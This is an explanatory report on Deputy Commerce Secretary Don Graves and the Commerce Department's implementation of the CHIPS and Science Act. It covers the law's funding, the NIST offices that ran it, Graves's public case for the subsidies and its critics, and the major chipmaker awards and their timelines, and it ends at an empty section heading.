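# Don Graves and the CHIPS and Science Act at the US Department of Commerce

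## The law, the offices that ran it, and Don Graves's job

Don Graves is an American lawyer who served as US Deputy Secretary of Commerce, the department's second-ranking post, from May 2021 to January 2025. During his term, the department set up and ran the $50 billion program that Congress created in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 to revive computer chip manufacturing in the United States. Graves argued publicly for the money before Congress approved it and spoke for the program afterwards. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, was the cabinet member responsible for the program, and two new offices handled the spending.

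### What the act gave Commerce

The Commerce Department's *A Strategy for the CHIPS for America Fund* (2022), published a month after the law passed, sets out how the money was divided. Of the $50 billion, $39 billion was for manufacturing incentives. Companies could apply for help to build, expand or modernize chip factories (fabs), packaging and testing plants, and plants that make the industry's materials and equipment. The department expected about $28 billion of this to go to leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced processes and include the chips that train and run AI models. At least $10 billion was for older and current-generation chips and for suppliers.

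The other $11 billion was for research and development. It had to cover a National Semiconductor Technology Center, which is a research consortium of government, companies and universities; a program in advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together in one unit; up to three manufacturing institutes; and work on the precise measurements that chipmaking depends on.

Congress also let the secretary issue up to $75 billion in direct loans and loan guarantees. This was authority to lend, not additional grant money, and the cost of subsidizing any loans would come out of the incentive money. The Internal Revenue Service, part of the Treasury, would run a separate tax credit. As enacted, the credit was worth 25 percent of what a company invested in a plant for making chips or chipmaking equipment, provided that construction began between 2023 and the end of 2026. Companies could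 claim it on top of a Commerce award.

Many speeches about the act, including Graves's, cite a slightly larger figure, $52 billion, which includes money for other parts of the government, such as the Defense and State departments. Commerce's share came with conditions. Companies that took it could not significantly expand chipmaking in China for ten years, with limited exceptions, and could not spend public funds on dividends or share buybacks. Builders had to pay construction workers the local prevailing wage.

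Congress acted because the country's share of world chipmaking had shrunk. At a roundtable in Detroit before the law passed, Graves said it had fallen from 37 percent of global supply in 1990 to 12 percent (*Remarks by U.S. Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024) gives similar figures for production capacity, 36 percent in 1990 and 10 percent in 2020. More worrying, the United States made none of the most advanced chips. A chip shortage during the pandemic had also held up car production and raised car prices, but the act could do little about that because a fab takes years to build. Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, then the department's chief economist, described the act as a long-term answer more than a short-term fix in the Statecraft interview *How to Allocate $52 Billion in CHIPS Funding*.

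Congress had authorized both the incentives and the research in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, but it had not appropriated money for them when Graves arrived at Commerce in May 2021. The appropriation took another fifteen months.

### Graves and the deputy secretary's post

Before becoming deputy secretary, Graves worked in economic policy and community lending. Under President Obama he oversaw small-business lending programs at the Treasury, ran the President's Council on Jobs and Competitiveness, led the federal effort to help Detroit recover, and then served as Vice President Joe Biden's domestic and economic policy director. He later headed corporate responsibility at KeyBank, based in his home city of Cleveland, and advised Biden's 2020 campaign. The Senate confirmed him 89 to 7 on May 13, 2021. He left on January 20, 2025, after about two hours as acting secretary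 between Raimondo's resignation and the naming of another acting secretary. *Don Graves*, his official Commerce Department biography, describes him as the 19th deputy secretary, though some other lists have him as the 18th. He has since founded a consulting firm, Highland Creek Advisors, whose founding team includes his former chief of staff and several others from the department.

*Deputy Secretary of Commerce* (2011), an internal Commerce Department order, defines the deputy secretary's duties loosely. The deputy is the secretary's principal deputy "in all matters affecting the Department" and fills in when the secretary is absent or the post is vacant. The secretary assigns any other duties, which can include day-to-day management of the department, but only "as may be specified by the Secretary". The only powers the order itself grants come with seats on two loan boards that Congress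 set up in 1999, one for steel companies and one for oil and gas.

In practice, deputies often act as the department's chief operating officer, managing budgets, staffing and administration while the secretary deals with the president, Congress and the press. Georgetown University's *Don Graves*, a page about his spring 2025 fellowship there, describes him in that role. So does the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Don Graves*, a 2026 speaker biography, which puts the department at nearly 50,000 people with a budget of $160 billion. But a department's chief operating officer is not automatically in charge of any one program, so whatever authority Graves had over the CHIPS money would have had to come from Raimondo.

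### Two new offices inside NIST

On August 25, 2022, President Biden signed an executive order on carrying out the act. According to the White House's *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Implement the CHIPS and Science Act* (2022), a steering council would coordinate the agencies, and three White House officials would chair it: Brian Deese for economic policy, Jake Sullivan for national security and Alondra Nelson for science. The order gives Commerce's seat on the council to the secretary.

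The department's strategy followed on September 6. It put two new offices inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency for measurement science, because NIST had technical expertise, long experience working with industry and a strong administrative staff. The CHIPS Program Office would negotiate and award the manufacturing incentives, and the CHIPS Research and Development Office would run the research programs.

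Later that month, Raimondo and the White House named the program's leaders in the Commerce Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS for America Leadership*. Michael Schmidt, who had managed the expanded child tax credit at the Treasury, became director of the Program Office. Todd Fisher, who had spent 30 years in finance, much of it at the private equity firm KKR, joined as an interim adviser and became chief investment officer. Eric Lin, who ran a NIST laboratory, temporarily led the research office. Two more advisers, Donna Dubinsky and J.D. Grom, worked in Raimondo's office. Chatterji moved to the White House as coordinator.

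Schmidt was the office's first employee. "There's nothing — no people, no processes, no strategy," he recalled in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, a long interview he gave with Fisher and Sara Myers, who was the office's head of operations and chief of staff. The office could spend about $780 million on administration, 2 percent of its incentive fund, though he expected that money to last 20 to 30 years. In the first months it had about five employees and up to 30 people on loan from elsewhere in Commerce.

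On Schmidt's first day, Raimondo promised from the White House podium that the rules for applicants would be out in six months. They were published on February 28, 2023, after roughly three months of writing and three of negotiation with other agencies. Raimondo also gave Schmidt two weeks to design the organization. By his and Fisher's account, she was the lead recruiter and assigned a senior aide to work on hiring full time. Once the office was trying to close its awards, she reviewed each deal with the team every Monday morning. Schmidt and Fisher ran the negotiations themselves and brought in the department's general counsel when they got stuck. Both men also sat on an investment committee that judged the applications and decided how large an award each project needed.

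Chatterji's job was to coordinate the agencies. He told Statecraft that he spent half his time talking to the departments that had money under the act, and the rest briefing White House colleagues and explaining the program to outsiders. Ryan Harper later took over from him.

Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, oversaw the agency that housed both offices and was more directly involved in the research office. The research office took longer to find a settled leader. Its permanent team arrived only in June 2023, and Lora Weiss was its director when the inspector general's office opened a review of hiring that August (Bachman, 2023, *Evaluation of CHIPS Workforce Management*). By May 2024 Locascio was acting director. She led the $11 billion research effort until she left the government, according to Semafor's *Top Biden science and tech official on Trump, China*, and Briana Frisone continued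 the work.

The two offices hired quickly. They had taken on 149 people by September 11, 2023, against a goal of 135 by the end of that month, and 187 by the middle of January 2024. Congress had allowed up to 25 appointments at higher salaries than most civil servants get, and the offices used other special authorities to skip parts of the usual process. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General still faulted NIST for having no comprehensive workforce plan, which would have assessed the skills it needed, its vacancies and the risks of leaving them open. CHIPS officials answered that there had been no time to write one. Myers said more bluntly in the Statecraft interview that the office hired good leaders, told them to find the best people, and was then criticized for not having the paperwork. She has a point about results, since the offices beat their September goal. But the inspector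 general's staff also noted that companies applying for CHIPS money had to submit workforce plans of their own, and NIST accepted both of the staff's recommendations.

### What Graves did, and what remains unknown

The best-documented part of Graves's work on the act came before it was law. At SEMICON West 2021, the chip industry's trade show, he called the bill his department's top priority and said passage was perhaps weeks or even days away. Congress passed it the following summer. According to Shannon Davis, web editor of the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, he also asked chipmakers to help decide how to invest the money, and argued that paying for a couple of big fabs would be the wrong approach. His team was already working through surveys of the industry. In December 2021 he made a similar public appearance at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which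 announced the event as *Fireside Chat with Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves* (2021).

In 2022 he argued for the funding outside Washington. He spent a day in Albany and Syracuse with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, where they toured a nanotechnology center and possible sites for chip production and called for Congress to pass the $52 billion, then part of a broader competition bill. The Commerce Department's *Deputy Secretary Graves Visits Upstate New York Tech Hubs* describes the trip. In Detroit he appeared with Senator Debbie Stabenow and said that he and Raimondo had both been urging Congress to act. Schumer and Stabenow already supported the money, so these visits look more like public campaigning than attempts to win over doubtful legislators. The official whom Commerce credited with helping to lead the legislative strategy was Grom.

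After the law passed, Graves became one of the program's traveling speakers. Elrod (2023), in *CHIPS for America Delivering Results One-Year In*, a memo from the program's director of external affairs, gave a sample of events from the first year. Graves has five to himself:

- a research roundtable at North Carolina State University (November 2022)
- visits to chip companies in the Santa Barbara area, with a roundtable (November 2022)
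- a workforce roundtable in Denver (April 2023)
- another in Seattle, with a tour of Nvidia's robotics lab (May 2023)
- a speech to the sheet metal workers' union (August 2023)

Graves and Raimondo also hosted 13 governors at SelectUSA, the government's conference for foreign investors. Most of his own events were about research and training. He also discussed the program with historically Black colleges at a roundtable in Atlanta, and the department published his remarks as *Remarks by U.S. Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*. He was still making the general case for the program in December 2023, when he told an audience that the country was working to "reclaim much of the leadership" in chips, as quoted in Semafor's *Top Biden official* (2023).

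No source found so far gives Graves a defined job in the CHIPS program, such as a seat on the investment committee, a role in hiring or budgeting for its two offices, or a say in choosing who got money. Schmidt, Fisher and Myers talked to Statecraft at length about who had helped them and never mentioned him. Bachman addressed the inspector general's hiring report to Locascio, Schmidt and NIST's head of human resources, not to Graves. Graves's official biography doesn't mention CHIPS. Neither of his later biographies lists a post in the program, although Georgetown's describes him as leading on "industrial strategy" and the housing alliance's lists trade missions to Korea and Japan that dealt partly with semiconductors.

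Graves was certainly in a position to know about the program's troubles. Gustafson (2023), the department's inspector general, sent him a copy of her annual warning, *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce*, which included finding and keeping qualified CHIPS staff among the challenges. The heads of every Commerce agency were also on the distribution list, so this is weak evidence that he had any special responsibility for fixing the staffing problem. His role in the related area of supply chains is clearer, since he took part on the department's behalf in the first meeting of a White House council, which the Commerce Department described in *Biden-Harris Administration Highlights Commerce Actions at Launch of White House Council*.

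Graves may still have helped behind the scenes. A chief operating officer can help a new office a good deal, with little record of it, by lending it staff or getting other parts of the department to move faster. Myers credited the 30 borrowed employees, and the attention of senior operations and administrative staff around Commerce, with helping the Program Office get started, but she did not say who had arranged this support.

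## Graves's argument for making chips in the United States

Graves left a much fuller record of his public case for the subsidies than of any work inside the program. He made that case in speeches and interviews from 2021 to the end of 2024, and it changed little. He argued that companies had ignored risks that fell on the whole country. Foreign governments were paying for chip plants, he said, so production would keep moving abroad unless Washington paid too. He also argued that the money had to build up an industry, with suppliers, universities and trained workers, because a few new plants would not be enough.

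### Why companies would not do it alone

Graves's argument started from a market failure. In late 2022, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at the Georgetown Business School Forum*, he named chips and clean energy as areas where private industry "had not factored in our national and economic security interests". Economists call this kind of problem an externality. A carmaker that buys the cheapest chips keeps the savings. If the supply fails, the carmaker loses sales, but it does not pay for the losses to laid-off workers, other industries and the military. So it will spend less on a safe supply than the country would want. Graves also blamed politicians for relying for years on deregulation and tax cuts instead of public investment.

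Graves drew most of his evidence from the pandemic. In a 2022 speech in Detroit, he said that car prices had driven a third of core inflation the year before, mainly because of a chip shortage. The average electric car needs more than 2,000 chips, about twice as many as a gasoline car. In the same speech, he warned that Taiwan made 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips.

The carmakers' chip shortage and the dependence on Taiwan are different problems. Carmakers had sent workers home for lack of older, simpler chips, as Raimondo later pointed out, and a leading-edge fab would not have helped them. In 2021, Graves described two crises, one of immediate shortage and one of long-term leadership, at an event on Korea that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published as *Supply Chain Resilience*. The Taiwan figure is the better argument for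 what the act mainly paid for, because a war or blockade there could cut off most of the world's supply, and no single buyer of chips has much reason to pay to prevent that.

The next part of Graves's argument concerned foreign subsidies. He told the Detroit audience that China had spent about $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014 and would have almost a quarter of world capacity by 2030. He repeated the $150 billion figure at CSIS in July 2022, days before Congress passed the act, and said the United States was "playing catch up", according to the transcript of *Partnership for Prosperity*. The most advanced production had not gone to China, however, so his warning at SEMICON West in December 2021 was more relevant because it included Taiwan. Davis quoted him as saying that without the right incentives, "other countries will pull away from the U.S."

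In *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that defends the grants, cited a study of the cost of owning a fab for ten years. The study found that this cost was 25 to 50 percent higher in the United States than elsewhere, and that foreign incentives accounted for 40 to 70 percent of the gap. If those figures are right, subsidies explain much of why production left, but matching the foreign incentives would still leave an American fab roughly 8 to 30 percent more expensive.

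Graves said in Detroit that Samsung and Intel had indicated their recent American investments depended on the $52 billion, but companies hoping for a subsidy have an incentive to say so. Samsung had unveiled its plan for a $17 billion American fab in the spring of 2021, more than a year before Congress approved the money, though it may well have been counting on the subsidy. In July 2022 Graves also cited a $200 million expansion in Connecticut by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, as the sort of investment that does not "happen automatically", but ASML had announced it before the act passed.

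### More than "a couple big fabs"

Graves told SEMICON West that "a couple big fabs" was "clearly not the right approach" because new plants need a healthy industry around them to last. At CSIS the following July, he said that chip design, the companies that make chipmaking tools, and packaging also had to be secure. He had noted in 2021 that a chip can cross oceans several times before it reaches a laptop. A new fab therefore removes only one of the places where supply can fail.

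Graves's favorite example was upstate New York, which he cited at Georgetown and again a few months later. The Albany NanoTech Complex gives startups, smaller companies and universities a place to design and prototype chips, and a state university program, partly funded by Commerce, trains workers for the industry. Micron, which makes memory chips, had committed to build in Syracuse. Graves predicted that the region would help create hundreds of new chip companies, but he did not explain where that number came from.

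Graves returned most often to the need for trained workers. At SEMICON West he complained that colleges were not producing graduates who would work in the industry, and he wanted training to begin as early as middle school. In a June 2024 interview with Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, he said a trained workforce was the biggest concern he heard from chief executives. He also wanted the benefits to reach rural areas and communities of color, so his argument was partly about regional development.

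Graves insisted that none of this meant picking winners. At Georgetown he said the aim was to build ecosystems "that enable more winners". Raimondo was blunter in a February 2024 speech, which CSIS published as *Secretary Raimondo* (2024). More than 600 companies had expressed interest, and she said a significant majority would get nothing, including some with excellent proposals. She admitted that choosing companies was risky but saw "way more risk in doing nothing". Her account is closer to how the manufacturing incentives worked, because an office that turns away most applicants is picking companies, even if their suppliers and neighbors also gain. Graves's description fits the research and regional programs better.

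### The 2023 speech to the technology industry

Graves gave one of the fullest versions of his argument in a speech to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, on January 31, 2023, four weeks before the department published its rules for applicants. The department published the text as *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at the Information Technology Industry Council*. He described the United States and its allies as being in a high-stakes competition with authoritarian governments.

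The administration responded with an industrial strategy built around groups of technologies, which Graves credited to a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The three groups were clean energy, biotechnology and computing. Computing included chips, artificial intelligence and quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small particles to process information. Graves grouped the computing technologies together because they were changing every part of the economy, from household appliances to defense, and driving military modernization.

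He then set out three aims, the first of which was to invest at home. This included the chip money, $500 million for regional technology hubs, and a $1 billion competition that had already chosen 21 regional projects. He argued that an industrial strategy that neglected workers would repeat past failures.

The second aim was to protect American technology through export controls and reviews of foreign investment. The department was also considering reviews of American investment abroad. Graves's main example was Russia. After it invaded Ukraine, 38 countries agreed to restrict what they sold to Russia, and he said the Russians were taking chips out of dishwashers, refrigerators and breast pumps to repair military equipment. Graves used this only to show that export controls worked, but it also illustrates why a country might want its own chip supply.

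The third aim was to work with allies on supply chains and common standards. Graves had said in 2021 that the United States could not meet demand alone, and in July 2022 that it would not dominate the industry even with the act in force. He made the point again in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at Temple University Japan*, a speech that the university's *Diplomacy Week* (2023) dates to September 27, 2023. He told the students that building at home did not mean "going it alone", because it made the United States a better partner in innovation.

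The second and third aims can conflict. Graves visited Seoul a week before the Tokyo speech, when Korean chipmakers were a month from losing a one-year waiver from American limits on sending equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US to ensure Korean chipmakers' smooth operation regarding China curbs* (2023) reports that he promised Washington would "do everything" to let them keep operating in China or elsewhere. To keep an ally's support, the department had to soften its controls for that ally's companies.

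### The national security strategy

By 2024 Graves was putting national security first. In January he spoke to a business group, the National Foreign Trade Council, about an approach to security centered on economic strength. He gave five examples of government and business working together: emerging technology, cybersecurity, the defense industry, supply chains and the environment. He mentioned chips in only one clause, near the end of the speech.

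He also told the council that a department-wide security strategy would appear "in the coming weeks". He had promised in Tokyo that it would appear in 2023. It came out in December 2024, a few weeks before the administration left office, so the officials who prepared it had little time to use it.

*The Decisive Decade* was the Commerce Department's first national security strategy. It has five pillars:

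- critical and emerging technologies, including chips, AI and quantum technology
- global peace, stability and security
- cybersecurity and the digital economy
- critical supply chains
- safe environments, which covers climate, commercial space activity and the oceans

The Commerce Department's case for making chips in the United States was partly that a lead in basic technologies is self-reinforcing, so lost ground is hard to recover. It cited solar panels as a warning. Americans invented them, but production moved overseas because the country lacked the capacity to make them at scale. Manufacturers learn by making things, so a country that loses its factories can lose the skills too.

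The department blamed two market failures. Foreign subsidies had distorted competition in chips, and companies often avoid investing in new technology because the risks are high and others may capture much of the reward. The strategy's footnote for the first claim cites only Graves's own January 2023 speech, so the strategy is a good record of what he and the department believed but not independent evidence that they were right.

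The supply chain pillar aimed to avoid over-reliance on any one country or region, particularly an adversary. Taiwan is friendly, but it is still a problem because so much production is there. The department worried about older chips as well, because China was spending billions on them and could make American and allied plants unprofitable. "When national security is at stake, we cannot defer to the invisible hand," it concluded. It did not, however, want the country to make everything itself.

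The department treated AI mostly as a separate subject. It described the new AI Safety Institute at NIST, which would develop ways to measure AI models' abilities and risks, and said its export control bureau was working on controls for AI. It said adversaries would look for ways around export controls in general, so success would realistically often mean delaying them and raising their costs. Where an adversary could buy elsewhere, controls imposed by the United States alone might hurt American companies and achieve nothing.

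Graves signed the foreword, in which he said he had led several department-wide efforts, including a group on threats from emerging technologies and a reorganization of the department's intelligence office. The claim that he wrote the strategy comes from his own biography.

Graves presented this argument on December 16, 2024, in a conversation with Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security. The center's event page, *Virtual Event* (2024), lists semiconductors and AI among the technologies Commerce handles. In the remarks quoted in the department's press release, *Deputy Secretary Graves Spotlights Commerce Department's Growing National Security Role*, Graves mentioned neither technology and kept to the broader point that economic security was increasingly important to national security.

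### How much of the case rested on AI

Very little of Graves's argument for making chips in the United States concerned AI. He mentioned AI three times in his January 2023 speech, as part of a group of computing technologies, as the subject of a new NIST framework for managing risk, and as a field that needed international standards. He listed it next to chips in Tokyo that September and in a 2024 interview with Manufacturing Dive, but did not mention it in Detroit or to the trade council. His separate April 2022 speech on AI and the economy was about managing risk and bias, not chips.

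It was Raimondo who explicitly used AI to argue for making chips in the United States. At CSIS in February 2024, she said that training a single large language model takes tens of thousands of leading-edge chips, and that "You can't lead in AI if you don't lead in making leading-edge chips." She acknowledged that this was a new reason for an existing program, since people had hardly been talking about generative AI when the work began.

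Taken literally, the claim doesn't fit her own statement that the United States already led in AI models and chip design while making none of the leading-edge chips it needed. A more defensible version is that a lead built on chips from one distant place could disappear quickly, and she came close to saying this when she called it a "shaky foundation". Graves had raised much the same worry about Taiwan in 2022, with less at stake. But in these speeches he never argued that the country needed its own fabs to stay ahead in AI.

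### The case against the subsidies

Scott Lincicome, an economist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long opposed chip subsidies. In an August 2025 newspaper column, which the blogger CAV (2025) quoted at length, he argued that the United States became the world's technological leader because competitive markets rewarded innovation and punished mistakes. Government money weakens that punishment, and in a later article Lincicome (2026) warned of politicized "zombie companies" that absorb resources and hold back innovation.

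Cost is the simplest objection. In June 2024 testimony to Congress, published by the Cato Institute, Lincicome cited reports that Taiwan's TSMC wanted American taxpayers to cover the higher costs of making chips in Arizona, and that the price of Samsung's new Texas factory had passed $25 billion. In 2021, Graves had put Samsung's planned investment at $17 billion. Pollard and Brown of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, overstated the cost of the chip subsidies in *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* (2026) by using $280 billion, the total for the whole act.

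ITIF replies that the grants offset what other governments already offer. That explains why the United States might need a subsidy to attract a fab, but not whether the fab is worth the price. On Graves's argument, the extra cost is like an insurance premium against losing the country's chip supply from Taiwan. Whether it is worth paying depends on how likely that loss is and how much damage it would do. He estimated neither in these speeches.

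Critics also expect companies to become dependent on aid, and Intel is their main example. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced it would convert Intel's promised subsidies into a stake of about 10 percent. Lincicome called this the mission creep that opponents of the act had predicted. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, argued in *When Washington Buys Intel, It Owns You Too* that years of federal support had failed to make Intel thrive. However, Intel had received only $2.2 billion of its $7.9 billion by then, according to ITIF, so its case does not fully test the original grants.

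Some opponents of the stake did not think the grants had led to it. ITIF, for example, opposed the stake but defended the grants. The American Enterprise Institute, which usually favors markets, saw reasons to oppose the final act, but in *Where Are the CHIPS Going to Fall?* (2025) it conceded that the act had a "coherent rationale", since grants and tax incentives could encourage private investment while preserving competition. Lincicome responds that such a program will attract political interference. By February 2026 he could cite a growing number of cases, and in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* he counted direct government stakes in 12 companies.

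If the danger is that too much production sits in one place, fabs in friendly countries would reduce it too, perhaps for less money. Matthew Goodman of CSIS asked Graves in 2021 whether the push for American production conflicted with working with Korea. Graves replied that demand was growing so fast that the country needed both. Production figures support his answer, at least for the most advanced chips. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said at the same event that Taiwan made 92 percent of those chips and South Korea the other 8 percent. Buying them from allies would have meant buying mostly from Taiwan until someone paid for new fabs elsewhere.

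But allies can also bid against each other. In the Harvard National Security Journal, Kim (2025) wrote that the act had attracted $450 billion in private investment but had also provoked Chinese retaliation and a $380 billion subsidy race among members of the World Trade Organization. Graves raised this risk in 2021, when he said the United States and Korea had to coordinate to avoid weakening their own companies.

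Lincicome prefers tools such as long-term contracts and prizes, which he thinks leave markets to decide where capital goes. The buyer in a contract for American chips would still cover the higher American cost through the price. The more important difference is that a prize pays only for success, so the company bears the loss if the project fails. The CHIPS awards also leave companies with some of that risk by paying them as they reach milestones. But a company has to find billions of dollars for a fab before it can sell any chips, and Graves thought the government should share that early risk. In October 2023, he told the Export-Import Bank's annual conference that he carried a card every day listing the foundations of a prosperous world economy. One of them was public investment that takes early risks "when markets can't" (EXIM transcript, 2023).

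## The awards to chipmakers and the dispute over their pace

Winning a manufacturing award took several steps. NIST laid them out in its funding notice, NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), and later in two guides, the *Full Application Process Fact Sheet* (2024) and the *Due Diligence Process Fact Sheet* (2024):

1. **Statement of interest.** From February 28, 2023, a company could tell the CHIPS Program Office about its project. It had to do this at least 21 days before applying.
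2. **Application.** The company could send an optional pre-application and get written feedback. To be eligible, it needed an offer of support from a state or local government.
3. **Merit review.** The office judged the project on six criteria: economic and national security, commercial viability, financial strength, technical feasibility, workforce plans and broader benefits. Security counted most. The office's investment committee could recommend an offer, hold the application for later or reject it, with no appeal.
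4. **Preliminary memorandum of terms.** The two sides signed a non-binding agreement on the size and form of the award.
5. **Checks and negotiation.** The office verified the company's claims, sometimes with a site visit, and could hire outside advisers at the company's expense. Meanwhile the lawyers worked out a contract.
6. **Final award.** A departmental committee approved the deal, and it became binding.
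7. **Payment.** The company got the money in installments as it reached milestones in construction, technology, production and sales. If it missed its target dates, the office could take back up to the full award, according to NIST's *FACT SHEET* on protecting taxpayers.

To decide how much to offer, the office estimated the return a company would earn on a fab without a grant and compared it with the lowest return the company would accept. If a fab would earn 9 percent a year, for example, and the company would build only for a return of 12 percent, the grant should raise the return to 12 percent and no further. Michael Schmidt, the office's director, told Statecraft that this was as much art as science.

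### Micron's award

Graves publicly endorsed one of the largest awards, to Micron, the only American maker of memory chips. On April 25, 2024, the department announced preliminary terms for up to about $6.14 billion in grants and $7.5 billion in loans. The money would support two factories in Clay, New York, near Syracuse, and one in Boise, Idaho. All three would make leading-edge DRAM, the memory that computers use while running. At the time, all leading-edge DRAM came from East Asia.

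Micron had asked for help with four fabs in New York. Officials declined to support the last two because they would not open until after 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Micron gets $6.2 billion chips award to spur plant expansion* (2024). Micron promised to spend $50 billion over six years on the other two and one in Idaho, so the grant would cover about 12 percent of the cost. The federal tax credit could be worth up to $12.5 billion, twice the grant, if all of that spending qualified, and New York State had promised another $5.5 billion.

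Three people cited AI as a reason for the award in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with Micron*. Gina Raimondo said advanced memory was crucial to American leadership in AI. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, said future AI research depended on such memory, and Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, pointed to growing demand from AI. Their argument was reasonable because Micron's DRAM goes into the high-bandwidth memory that new AI models need. Graves did not mention AI, but said the fabs would make the country a global leader in the leading-edge market and help "write the next chapter of economic prosperity in America."

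The final award came on December 10, 2024, seven and a half months later. The grant had grown slightly to $6.165 billion, with $4.6 billion for New York and $1.5 billion for Idaho, according to Reuters' *US finalizes $6.1 billion Micron chip-making subsidy* (2024). Micron turned down the loans, and a senior official would not tell Bloomberg why. The department expected the projects to raise the US share of advanced memory production from under 2 percent to about 10 percent by 2035. It also signed preliminary terms for up to $275 million to modernize Micron's plant in Manassas, Virginia, which would make older kinds of memory for cars and industry. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Awards CHIPS Incentives to Micron* quotes Kamala Harris, Raimondo and Mehrotra, but not Graves.

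### The four largest awards

| Company | Preliminary terms (2024) | Final award (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | March 20: $8.5 billion in grants, $11 billion in loans | November 26: $7.865 billion in grants, no loans |
| TSMC | April 8: $6.6 billion in grants, about $5 billion in loans | November 15: $6.6 billion in grants, about $5 billion in loans |
| Samsung | April 15: $6.4 billion in grants | December 20: $4.745 billion in grants |
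| Micron | April 25: $6.14 billion in grants, $7.5 billion in loans | December 10: $6.165 billion in grants, no loans |

All of these sums are maximums. Intel's grant fell by about $600 million because, the company said, Congress had required CHIPS money to pay for a separate military program, Secure Enclave. The money for that program also went to Intel, which won up to $3 billion to make secure chips for the Defense Department, bringing its two awards to nearly $10.9 billion.

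Samsung's grant fell by about a quarter after the company scaled back its plans in Texas. In ChinaTalk's *The CHIPS Act and National Security*, Ben Schwartz, the Program Office's former director for national security, put its planned investment at $40 billion in the summer of 2024. By December the figure was just under $37 billion, a cut of less than a tenth, so the smaller plan explains only part of the smaller grant. The government's share of the cost also fell, from about 16 percent to about 13.

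### Graves's two forecasts

Graves made two public predictions about timing, and the first was wrong. In December 2021 he said the act's passage was "very, very close", as Davis reported, but it did not become law for another eight months. Graves did not control Congress, but companies were waiting for the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), local media reported in January 2022 that GlobalFoundries was holding back construction plans for a second fab in Malta, New York, until the act passed.

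Graves's second prediction was more accurate. On December 13, 2023, two days after the first preliminary award, he told a Semafor audience not to be surprised by "some multibillion-dollar investments early in 2024", which could have meant the government's awards or the companies' own spending. On February 19, GlobalFoundries reached preliminary terms for $1.5 billion toward a $13 billion expansion. Intel followed in late March and TSMC in April, both with multibillion-dollar grants. His prediction was therefore right about company spending, and also about government awards if late March counts as early in the year.

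The prediction was fairly safe, though, because the Program Office had begun making preliminary offers around Thanksgiving, and its chief investment officer, Todd Fisher, had already flown to California to discuss one with Intel's chief executive. The agreements announced that spring were also non-binding. The first binding award worth several billion dollars went to TSMC, and it came only in November.

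### The complaint about pace

The strongest evidence that the program was slow is its own calendar:

- **August 9, 2022:** Biden signs the act.
- **December 11, 2023:** The department announces the first preliminary award, about $35 million for the defense company BAE Systems, 16 months after the signing.
- **September 24, 2024:** It announces the first final award, up to $123 million for Polar Semiconductor, after more than 25 months.
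- **Last quarter of 2024:** The first large payments arrive, with $1.5 billion for TSMC and $1.1 billion for Intel by the companies' own accounts.

The Congressional Research Service found that Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries had all pushed back production timelines while they waited for awards. In December 2023 Samsung postponed full production at its new fab in Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2025, and some trade media blamed slow federal funding. The next month TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab by at least a year and gave uncertainty about its award as one reason. TSMC had already delayed its first Arizona fab for a different reason, a lack of skilled workers.

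One applicant complained in 2024 that getting an award had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Intel* (2024) quotes Troy Balderson, a Republican congressman from Ohio, calling Intel's final award "long-awaited". The Semiconductor Industry Association, which had lobbied for the act, congratulated GlobalFoundries on its award and urged Washington to finalize more awards "expeditiously". None of these complaints mentioned Graves.

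The officials who ran the program blamed most of the delay on bargaining. Companies were slower to apply than the office had expected, and Intel's last application arrived only around September 2023. The leading-edge companies asked for a combined $70 billion or more and ended up with about $25 billion. Fisher said the commercial terms, such as the amount, the period and the milestones, took by far the longest. Intel's preliminary deal alone took four months.

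Then the companies objected to the draft contracts. They wanted to know when the government could stop paying or demand its money back, and who would be running the office in ten years. Schmidt and Fisher had hoped the lawyers would settle this, but the two ended up spending a week at TSMC's headquarters going through the details. They had to explain a law that bars the use of federal money for travel on foreign airlines. TSMC's lawyer told Schmidt that Japan had no contract with the company and simply paid on evidence of its investment. Schmidt suspected this oversimplified Japan's system, but thought it still showed how much more complicated the American one was. Fisher said that in June 2024 nobody on the team expected to finish all the deals.

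The department defended the time it took by arguing that it had to protect public money. In October 2023, Raimondo told a Senate committee that one test of the program would be whether her department was "a good steward of taxpayer dollars" (*CHIPS and Science Implementation and Oversight*, 2023). Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, asked Schwartz why the government had not relied on the tax credit, which needs no negotiation. Schwartz replied that a single fab can cost $30 billion, so officials had to bargain with each company to make $39 billion go far enough. He also thought uncertainty about the size of the awards had drawn in more private investment than a flat tax break would have.

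Through bargaining, the office held the leading-edge companies to about a third of what they had asked for and got TSMC to add a third Arizona fab to the two it had already announced. These results justify the months spent on award amounts and project scope better than the months spent on contract terms, which the office had not expected to negotiate so heavily.

### Child care and other conditions

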